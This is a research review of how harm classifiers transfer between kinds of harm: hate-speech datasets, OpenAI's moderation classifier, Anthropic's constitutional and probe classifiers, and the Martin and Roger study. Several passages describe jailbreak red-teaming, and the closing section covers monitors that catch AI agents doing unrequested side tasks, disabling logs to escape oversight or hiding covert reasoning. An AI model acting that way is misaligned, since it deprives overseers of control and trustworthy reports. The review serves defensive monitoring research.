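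Transfer also depends on whether datasets define hate speech the same way. Yuan and Rizoiu (2024) note that transfer is poor even between datasets from the same platform, and point to the lack of an agreed definition specific enough to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, trained a classifier on tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither, and counted the offensive ones as harmless. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges 16 datasets and counts offensive posts as hateful, a choice it describes as a simplification. A classifier trained under one rule and tested under the other would get a low score even if it recognized every offensive post. Part of the transfer gap in this literature therefore comes from differences in labelling policy, and doesn't show that classifiers fail to recognize unfamiliar abuse.

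Training on broader data also helped. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) found that combining datasets improved transfer even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. In a doctoral thesis, Pamungkas found that a dataset with no particular topic was a better starting point for detecting specific kinds of abuse than a narrowly focused one.

### From hate against one group to hate against another

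The closest parallel to hazard transfer is *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), in which Yoder, Ng and colleagues built separate collections of hate speech against ten groups, including women, Jews and Black people. To keep differences between datasets from affecting the comparison, they drew equal amounts of hate speech for each group from the same four datasets and set the share of hateful posts at 30%. They then trained a small BERT-type model on each collection and tested it on all ten.

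F1 on hateful posts was often above 70 when classifiers were trained and tested on the same target group, and below 40 when the groups were different. A classifier that flagged every post would get an F1 of 46, because it would have 30% precision and 100% recall. Of the 90 combinations with different training and test groups, 80 scored below 46.

Low recall explains the worst results. The classifier trained on hate against Jews had an F1 of 79.9 on that group and 14.3 on hate against women. If its flags were at least as accurate as random ones, an F1 of 14.3 means it caught fewer than 10% of the hateful posts about women.

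Shared targets were a strong predictor of success. Yoder and colleagues repeated the experiment with the groups merged into three categories:

| Trained on hate about | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 76.6 | 73.7 | 41.8 |
| Religion | 56.3 | 78.5 | 30.2 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48.1 | 48.4 | 70.9 |

Classifiers trained on hate speech about race detected hate speech about religion nearly as well as those trained on religion. The researchers suggest that the targets overlap, since hateful posts often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group, and attack Jews in both religious and racial terms. Whether the target group was socially dominant or marginalized made less difference. On hate against dominant groups, the classifier trained on hate against marginalized groups scored 61.3, and the one trained on hate against dominant groups scored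 57.9. The classifier trained on marginalized groups had about 20 times as much training data, covering a wider range of targets.

The choice of harmless posts may have made transfer look worse. Each collection's harmless posts mentioned either the same group as its hateful posts or no group at all. When many harmless posts mention no group, the group's name becomes a useful clue that a post is hateful, but this clue stops working when the target changes.

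*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* reports much better transfer than Yoder and colleagues found. Its dataset covers five domains of hate (religion, gender, race, politics and sports), with all the posts from one platform and labelled under one scheme. Classifiers trained on other domains achieved 96% of the performance of classifiers trained on the target domain. That figure is a ratio of overall scores, so it doesn't measure how many hateful posts the classifiers missed. Still, the difference between the two studies suggests that transfer between targets depends heavily on how researchers assemble the data.

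### HateCheck's functional tests

An overall score on a new dataset can show that a classifier fails without showing what it gets wrong. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, uses a method from software engineering in which each test checks one behaviour. The researchers chose 29 behaviours after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests use hateful statements, such as threats, slurs or hate with altered spelling. The other eleven use hard negatives, which are non-hateful statements that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

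Many of the 3,728 test cases come from templates with a gap for a group's name, so the same sentence can test a classifier on seven target groups. Five trained annotators checked each case, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones.

They tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different Twitter dataset, and two commercial products. One of the products was Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

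| Test | Correct verdict | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly dehumanizing statements | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Statements that reject hate ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

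All three classifiers seem to have relied heavily on particular words and phrases. Perspective was the most accurate overall and caught 89.5% of the hateful cases, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It did worst of the three on statements that reject hate. SiftNinja, the other commercial product, caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

Accuracy also varied by target group, although the templated sentences were identical except for the group named. The first BERT model classified 34.9% of the cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The second classified only 37.1% of the cases about disabled people correctly. Both models had macro-F1 scores of about 70 on held-out tweets from their own training datasets, and those scores did not show these gaps.

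HateCheck can reveal a weakness but can't show that a classifier is generally reliable. Its sentences are short and in English, and a model that passes a test may still fail on the same behaviour in a longer or less obvious post. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

### Adapting a classifier to real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier for its own services. The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The public examples were mostly short posts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users sent much longer texts. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because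 many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

One of the three methods OpenAI used to close the gap was synthetic data. For self-harm and graphic violence, where public examples were scarce, GPT-3 wrote the first training examples from templates that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text. The model also tended to treat the names of groups as hateful, so the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a blanket. Performance fell when they added a large amount of synthetic text and took its labels from the prompts without checking them.

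Another method was active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which real examples people should label. OpenAI took some examples at random, some that the classifier scored as likely violations and some that it was least sure about. About 40% of the examples chosen this way violated the policy, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection. Active learning is less suited to finding a hazard that the classifier doesn't recognize at all, because the classifier confidently gives examples of that hazard low scores and only the random part of the selection can find them. Self-harm appeared in just 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so 2,000 random prompts would contain about one example.

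The third method was domain-adversarial training, a way of making two domains look alike to the classifier. An extra part of the network, the critic, gives each example a score and learns to make the average scores of public and production examples as different as possible. The rest of the network learns to minimize

classification error + 0.01 × (the difference in average critic scores)

OpenAI used 100,000 unlabelled production examples for this.

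The researchers measured performance on real traffic with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training.

| Category | Public data | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 / 0.491 | 0.551 / 0.476 | 0.843 / 0.818 |
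| Harassment | 0.258 / 0.369 | 0.326 / 0.356 | 0.453 / 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 / 0.281 | 0.086 / 0.296 | 0.621 / 0.632 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 / 0.453 | 0.093 / 0.507 | 0.443 / 0.533 |

Adversarial training helped most when the classifier was weak and had no labelled production data. On self-harm, it closed about two fifths of the performance gap between training on public data alone and training on the full set. On hate, it slightly reduced performance once other data were available. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not find features that worked well for both public and production text, which corresponds to a large λ in the domain-shift bound.

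For most categories, labelled examples from production traffic made the biggest difference. Graphic violence was an exception, since adversarial training with synthetic data reached 0.507 without any such examples, while ordinary training with them reached 0.443. All of these experiments test known categories of harm in a new kind of text, so they don't show whether a classifier trained on hate would catch self-harm.

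### Tests with large language models

More recent models have narrowed the gap between datasets. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned embedding models with up to 7 billion parameters to detect hate that contains no slurs or explicit insults. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Compared with the best earlier methods, macro-F1 rose by at most 1.1 points on the dataset used for training but by up to 20.35 points on other datasets.

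In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) ran a larger test of training breadth. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 36 English datasets, keeping each dataset's own labels. The resulting model, HIPPO, averaged 70.3 on 17 tasks, mostly measured by macro-F1. Copies of the same Qwen3 model, each fine-tuned on a single dataset, averaged 68.0, and HIPPO did better on 14 of the 17 tasks. These scores don't measure transfer, because the tasks come from datasets HIPPO was trained on, but Edman and colleagues also report substantial gains on unfamiliar datasets and languages.

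They also prompted GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, without any fine-tuning, and its results are more informative about the remaining gap. It averaged only 55.3 over the 17 tasks. On the five that involve deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive or otherwise abusive, it averaged 74.6 to HIPPO's 78.2. On the other 12, it averaged 47.2 to HIPPO's 67.0. Most of those require something more specific, such as identifying a dataset's own subcategories of sexism or the exact words that make a comment toxic. GPT-5 mini can recognize abuse fairly well, but it is worse at applying each dataset's conventions.

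A gap of about 4 points on the basic question is much smaller than the 17 points that the 2019 classifiers lost on average when tested on another dataset. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the datasets are different, the first figure compares two models while the second compares each classifier's scores on two datasets, and GPT-5 mini may have seen some of these public datasets in training.

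Other recent work is more cautious. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that prompting a large language model doesn't remove the gap in performance between domains. It cites a comparison on 16 text-classification datasets, in which smaller fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on most tasks, and a study that found language-model moderation systems made inconsistent decisions. Both studies cover earlier models. *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains detectors on synthetic hate speech written from the viewpoint of different personas, still calls poor transfer a common failure. Its best models exceed an F1 of 70 on three of four outside benchmarks, but results vary widely, with one model scoring 89.8 on one benchmark and 70.9 on another that defines its labels differently.

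### How far the comparison with weapons requests goes

Abuse depends mostly on tone and target. Hateful posts about different groups often use the same insults and sentence patterns, but the smaller classifiers often failed when the group changed. A request for help with a chemical weapon can be polite and name no victim. Its danger comes from its technical content, which has little in common with that of a malware request. This suggests that transfer between hazards should be harder than transfer between targets of hate, and that a classifier would need some technical knowledge to manage it. Current language models have far more of that knowledge than the BERT models of 2020 did.

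Disagreement over definitions may be less of a problem for weapons classifiers than for hate-speech classifiers. People disagree more often about whether a joke is hateful than about whether instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous. They still disagree about weapons-related material with legitimate uses, but in a narrower set of cases.

The kinds of error that HateCheck exposed have close parallels in chemical and cybersecurity hazards. A question about which cleaning products should never be mixed resembles a request for a toxic gas, much as "no one deserves to die" resembles a threat. A security analyst who pastes in malware to ask how to stop it is like someone who quotes hate to condemn it. A classifier that has learned to react to the names of chemicals or hacking tools would flag both the cleaning question and the analyst's request, just as the Waseem classifier flagged tweets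 about football.

OpenAI's most effective remedy, labelling real traffic, may not work for weapons because it requires enough harmful examples to label. Even self-harm was rare enough to make this difficult. Serious requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer, and a developer may have no confirmed examples when training begins.

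## A chemical-weapons classifier trained on synthetic conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on examples written by a language model, so it did not have to collect real requests. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a chemical weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need help with most of them.

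The prototype system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The improved version covered only chemical weapons. Its published constitution shows which harms the classifiers learned to flag and which to ignore.

### From a constitution to training data

The harmful part of the constitution covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 is a list of controlled substances in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Evading the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals also counts as harmful.

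The harmless part is much longer and contains three groups of topics:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | common medicines, cleaning products, school laboratory work |
| Harmless, unrelated to chemistry | gardening advice, persuasive essays, workout plans |
| Harmful, unrelated to chemistry | phishing scams, ransomware, planning a school shooting |

The researchers turned the constitution into training data in five steps.

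1. A helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, wrote queries across all the topics.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. Another language model removed any queries or answers in which the helpful-only model had refused the task by accident.
4. The researchers made many variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the surrounding instructions or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. This is called data augmentation, and it is meant to change the wording while keeping the meaning.
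5. They added a pool of harmless queries and answers from outside contractors. They did not use customers' conversations for this pool.

The contractors' examples were not enough to teach the classifiers what to allow. When the researchers kept those examples but removed the synthetic data based on the harmless constitution, performance fell sharply. Including the synthetic harmless data improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%.

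The researchers also trained the prototype on new attacks that a language model invented. They dropped this step from the improved version because the model's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels unreliable.

### Training the input and output classifiers

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier receives the conversation inside a fixed set of instructions that describe the task, and gives its verdict, harmful or not harmful, by predicting the next words. It learns to flag weapons requests and attempts to set up a code or cipher with the model it protects.

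The output classifier gives a score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. This complicates training, because each label describes a complete answer and the classifier has to judge an incomplete one. The researchers minimized

λ × (next-token prediction loss) + the sum, over all positions, of the cross-entropy between the final label and the score at that position

where cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The next-token term keeps the classifier practising ordinary language modelling, and λ sets how much that counts.

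At the start of training, the score at each position was the classifier's current estimate. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced it with the highest estimate up to that position. This matches the system in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

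### Refusals and computing cost

The researchers fine-tuned the prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. They then invited people to attack it for prizes, a practice known as red teaming. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes the result hard to interpret, because a system that refuses so much will block many attacks even if it is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

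For the improved version, they fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the harmless constitution, used more training data and augmentation, and reset the thresholds. They also tried the improved method with the prototype's constitution:

| | Prototype | Improved method, prototype's constitution | Improved method, chemical constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | about 44% | about 1.74% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
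| Added computing cost | high, no figure published | lower than the prototype's | 23.7% |

The fall from 44% to an extra 0.38 points is therefore due partly to a narrower constitution and partly to a better method. The extra 0.38 points are about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic said in its announcement was not statistically significant. The cost figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices for each model and the average length of real requests and answers.

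With the chemical classifiers, the system blocked 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude's own safety training.

The classifiers block people who ask about chemistry more often than users in general. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked another 3.4% of queries on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused, an increase about nine times that on general traffic. On harmless exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.5% for the chemistry part of MMLU, which covers high-school to professional knowledge, and 26.05% for the chemistry part of GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry.

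### Why the classifier ignores other harms

Sharma and colleagues state that the improved classifiers were "not trained to identify harmful information that is not related to chemical weapons". They give planning a bank robbery as an example.

The training data include many other harms, labelled "harmless". In the two-feature example from domain-shift theory, this labelling rules out "intent" as the rule the classifier could learn and leaves "topic and intent".

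Some entries seem designed to sharpen this distinction. Developing a targeting system is labeled harmful for a chemical weapon but harmless for an assassination. Scaling up production is labeled harmful for a Schedule 1 chemical but harmless for crops. To label all of these correctly, the classifier has to detect the chemical subject as well as the intent. The input classifier's instructions also specify that only harms caused by chemicals count.

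The training data included examples of non-chemical harms labelled as harmless. When the researchers removed these examples, the classifiers performed worse on chemical weapons, as they did when either of the other harmless groups was removed. The effect was clearest for the output classifier.

Anthropic's choice of starting model probably also made the classifier less effective on other hazards. The researchers compared a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, with one that had also had safety training. The pretrained version made the better classifier. The researchers suggest that safety training had broadened what the other version treated as harmful, to include any discussion of explosives, for example, and that this conflicted with the narrow constitution. Safety training can't be the whole explanation,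 because a version trained only to be helpful also did worse than the pretrained one. Still, a developer who wanted a classifier to catch unfamiliar hazards might prefer to keep the broader definition of harm that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

If this classifier lets a ransomware request through, it is behaving as it was trained to, so the miss would be weak evidence about whether a classifier trained on one hazard could work on others if its developers wanted it to. The main tests do not show this either, because they cover only harmless traffic and jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. Martin and Roger address transfer more directly in a 2026 experiment that reuses the chemical constitution.

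### Moving the method to another hazard

Anthropic calls its approach flexible because the constitution is ordinary text that people can rewrite when a new threat appears. To cover cyberattacks, for example, a developer would write lists of forbidden and permitted cyber content, generate new conversations, train a new classifier and set new thresholds. The developer could reuse the software for generating and augmenting data, along with most of the contractors' harmless examples.

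Each new hazard requires training another classifier, so this is neither hazard transfer nor policy transfer. A Constitutional Classifier does not take its full constitution as input when it classifies a conversation, so editing the constitution has no effect until someone retrains the classifier.

Each new constitution also requires expert work. For chemical weapons, Anthropic could refer to the schedules of an international treaty, but fraud and cyberattacks have no equivalent list. Each resulting classifier also needs its own tests. The same improved method gave a refusal rate of about 1.74% with the CBRN constitution and an increase of only 0.38 percentage points with the chemical one. A rate and an increase are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that a low false-positive rate on one hazard may not carry over to another.

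Training sets for different hazards can have conflicting labels. The chemical set labels ransomware harmless, while a cyber set would label it harmful, so a developer who merged the two would have to relabel the conflicting examples. Running separate classifiers, as Anthropic later did for Claude Fable 5, avoids this.

### The successor system of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system to use less compute and be harder to get past. They began with their own implementation of the earlier design, trained on a CBRN constitution, and made three main changes. First, they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. They then put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations.

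| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

When the probe passes a conversation on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 requires. Newer models and more efficient software account for some of the reduction. An updated second-stage classifier alone reduced the exchange classifier's computation to about a third.

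Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. The fall is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the earlier design.

The probe reads the activations of every layer and averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual word can't trigger a flag. Some conversations begin harmlessly and become harmful later. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score, because the label covers the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the average score at that position and τ, which they set to 1, controls how much the weights differ. Positions with low scores then add very little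 to the penalty, while a confident flag in a harmless conversation adds a lot.

Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in about 695,000 for the earlier design. The improvement may be real, but one vulnerability is too few to establish it. At the earlier rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

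The redesign did not broaden the range of hazards, since the constitution and all eight test questions concerned CBRN weapons. The probe and the second-stage classifier tended to make different mistakes despite being trained on the same distribution of data, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. But neither has been trained to flag harms outside the constitution, and combining them does not change that. More synthetic data of the same kind may not help much either, since the probe gained nothing from training on more than about a quarter of the examples.

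### What synthetic conversations leave out

A classifier trained this way can learn only from the kinds of request that the generator writes. According to *BARRED* (2026), synthetic datasets often fail to capture the full variety of a task, and labels from language models contain many errors. *BARRED* responds to both problems with a method for training guardrails entirely on synthetic data.

Augmentation addresses part of the variety problem. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of transformation generally made classifiers more robust. But translating or paraphrasing a question about nerve agents doesn't change its subject, so augmentation can't supply examples of a route to a weapon that the generator never covers.

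Experiments with images suggest that a mismatch between synthetic and real data can be serious. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) compares small neural networks trained on real images with others trained on synthetic ones, and tests both on real images. With few training examples, results varied much more between runs for the networks trained on synthetic images. Its advice is to use many more synthetic examples than real ones, to raise the chance that some closely resemble real data. It also finds that synthetic and real data may not overlap in practice, so rigorous tests on real data are needed. Text may behave differently, but the advice is relevant to a classifier whose harmful examples are all synthetic.

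The constitution's wording also limits the classifier. Most of the harmful list depends on the treaty's schedules, so it does not clearly cover dangerous chemicals missing from them. The harmless list includes "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, and the classifier learns the generator's interpretation of where basic information ends.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* that synthetic examples may also lack the complexity and noise of real data. They treat every initial label as unreliable until they have cleaned the data. But cleaning is most likely to remove borderline examples, because they are the hardest to label. Because of this difficulty, Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep harmless training examples away from the boundary. The classifier is then trained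 on few of the ambiguous questions that real chemists ask, which may contribute to its errors on GPQA.

A synthetic test can have the same gaps as synthetic training data. To guard against this, Sharma and colleagues included 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from their augmentation. These attempts test unfamiliar ways of asking but not unfamiliar subjects. Anthropic also invited the public to attack a chemical-weapons version of the system in February 2025. It withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In the automated test, no single transformation had worked on all ten questions.

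### The nuclear classifier on real traffic

Anthropic has also tried the nuclear classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on real conversations. Axios reported that by the time Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it had begun running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic.

Anthropic and the NNSA used synthetic test prompts because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic generated prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores agreed with the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. If the published recall of 94.8% was measured on prompts already used to refine the classifier, recall on new prompts would probably be lower.

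Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic tests, which contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The false alarms about news from the Middle East are one example. A list of warning signs written in advance can distinguish weapons development from nuclear medicine or power generation, but a sudden increase in conversations about a current crisis is harder to anticipate.

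The evidence that the classifier catches harmful requests in real use comes from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. It flagged their prompts. This is a better test than having attackers write prompts for the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were or whether any got through. It concludes that the classifier works well in deployment but doesn't publish a recall or false-positive rate for live traffic. Deployment therefore showed that synthetic tests missed some kinds of error, but not how much performance fell.

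### A probe trained to recognize high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did measure the fall. They trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful intent because it includes, for example, a patient asking about a dangerous symptom.

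GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote about 8,000 training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on certain words, so they split the task into steps. The model first wrote pairs of situations, varying the subject, the people involved and the type of consequence. It then turned each pair into two messages as similar as possible apart from the stakes, in various tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, along with examples dominated by telltale words.

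Even so, a classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and "minor" and "delightful" indicated low stakes. The final probe still relied partly on such words. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

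The preferred probe reads activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model. It learns two lists of weights, one to score each token and one to set how much that token counts. The overall score is the weighted average of the token scores.

The researchers tested the classifier on six outside datasets, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Five contain mainly human-written data, and the sixth consists of synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. Average length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic test data. Word frequencies also differed greatly. Their KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.02 between the synthetic training and test sets and ranged from 0.82 to 2.50 for the outside datasets.

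| | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC on synthetic test data | above 0.99 |
| Average AUC on the six outside datasets | about 0.916 |
| Recall of the best probe at a 1% false-positive rate, outside data | 43% |
| Recall of the best language-model classifier under the same conditions | 55% |

McKenzie and colleagues reasonably describe the probe's average AUC of 0.916 as robust generalization. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the probe misses more than half of the high-stakes conversations. They therefore recommend using it as a first filter, with a more compute-intensive model checking what it flags.

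The 43% figure is for a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on the outside data. A threshold chosen in advance on synthetic data might catch fewer cases, because the probe generally underestimated the stakes on the outside datasets.

The test data were also tidier than real traffic. GPT-4o labelled them, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases and made half of each dataset high-stakes. The labels seem fairly reliable. In a manual check, GPT-4o agreed with a human reviewer on 87% of examples, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 78%.

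Some of the outside data covered subjects that were rare or absent in training, such as psychological harm and hate speech. The probe had an AUC of 0.95 on one dataset with such prompts and 0.90 on another. This is modest evidence that a probe trained on many subjects under one broad label can recognize other subjects. We can infer little from it about a classifier trained on chemistry alone, with other harms labelled harmless. The probe did worse on the mental-health posts and the tool-use conversations. Among the posts, it often flagged short remarks that lacked context. A routine request for a share price in the tool-use conversations could be high-stakes because of the system it fed into. Kramár and colleagues at Google similarly conclude that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

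A few real examples from the new setting helped considerably. Adding 32 labelled examples improved the probe, and with more it outperformed the best prompted model. The synthetic data remained useful, since a probe trained on them and then fine-tuned on 256 examples from the new setting did better than one trained on those 256 alone.

Half of the added examples were high-stakes, and examples of that kind are hard to obtain for weapons. A developer can take harmless conversations from ordinary traffic, as Sharma and colleagues did to measure refusals, but the harmful ones would probably have to come from experts or red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training.

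## A cyber-harm classifier applied to other kinds of harm

In May 2026, Martin and Roger of the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether training a classifier on one kind of harm improves its verdicts on an unseen task. They trained one classifier on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks and another on conversations that a model wrote using Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution. The main test was spotting AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody requested. Training on cyber harm gave 75% of the improvement from training on agents directly. But it also made the classifier flag harms outside its stated policy (overflow) and keep applying that policy after the prompt changed (sticking).

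### Verdicts in a single token

Martin and Roger fine-tuned models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, including versions with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each prompt contains written criteria, a transcript, and an instruction to answer "1" if the transcript meets the criteria and "0" if it doesn't. Only that one token counts towards the training loss. The classifier's score is

log P("1") − log P("0")

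where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. A positive score means that the model favours "1", though an operator could set the threshold elsewhere.

They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights fixed. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,000 by 4,000 and B and A have an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

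The experiments used five datasets:

| Dataset | Size | What the classifier has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with cyber harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? |
| Film reviews | 25,000 reviews | Is the review positive? |
| Agent transcripts | 4,000 transcripts | Did the agent take a dangerous action that nobody requested? |
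| Covert reasoning | 1,500 reasoning traces | Was the model secretly working on another task? |

The film reviews are a control. Practice at giving one-token verdicts on any subject might improve a classifier, and training on film reviews shows how much of the gain comes from that practice.

In the agent transcripts, an AI agent receives a coding task and either completes it faithfully or also carries out an unrequested side task. The transcripts come from four environments. Martin and Roger used two for training and the other two for testing, so even a classifier trained on agent transcripts was tested on environments that were not in its training data. In the covert-reasoning data, a model answers a biology question, sometimes while trying to hide its work on a mathematics problem.

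### From personas to filtered conversations

A helpful-only model wrote the synthetic conversations. The published counts probably describe the cyber data, because the grading questions concern hacking, fraud and privacy.

1. The model wrote ten one-sentence descriptions of users, called personas. Each persona could plausibly make either a harmful or a harmless request.
2. It wrote 200 scenarios, 100 harmful and 100 harmless.
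3. For each combination of persona, scenario and label, it wrote up to 15 conversations, each with one request and one answer. The maximum was 10 × 200 × 2 × 15 = 60,000, which counts every scenario under both labels. The model produced 53,333.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted unauthorized access and whether the purpose was legitimate. The researchers used the grades to remove about one conversation in eight, which left 46,623.

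Using the same personas for both labels makes it harder for the classifier to label a request by who is asking. In the harmful conversations, the assistant complies with the request, so the classifier also trains on harmful answers. The generator was prompted to avoid ambiguous cases, as Anthropic had advised for its own classifiers, so the data contain few requests close to the boundary between the two labels.

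The cyber policy forbids hacking and malware, but also phishing, scams, stolen card data, stalking and harassment, so a classifier trained on this policy has not transferred to a new hazard when it catches an online scam. The policy also lists signs of harmful intent that apply well beyond computing, such as a lack of authorization or an attempt to avoid detection.

### How much carried over to AI agents

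The 75% figure is a share of a gap:

(score after cyber training − untrained score) / (score after direct training − untrained score)

If the untrained model had an AUC of 0.70 and direct training raised it to 0.90, for example, a classifier that recovered 75% of the gap would score 0.85. (These AUCs are invented for illustration.)

Training on cyber harm helped more than training on either of the other two outside sets, chemical harm and film reviews, so practice with the answer format can't explain most of the gain. The weaker result for chemical harm also suggests that learning to recognize just any kind of dangerous request isn't enough to produce the same gain.

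The difference most likely arises because cyber harm has more in common with the test. The criteria for agents cover sabotage, hidden side tasks and attempts to escape oversight, such as by disabling logs. Cyberattacks often involve similar actions on similar systems, while making a chemical weapon does not. But shared vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because training on cyber harm also transferred strongly to the covert-reasoning task, which concerns biology and mathematics.

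Martin and Roger also asked models to summarize agent transcripts before and after cyber training. After training, the models mentioned the side task about as often as before, but more often described it as suspicious. This suggests that training changed how the models judged the side task more than whether they noticed it.

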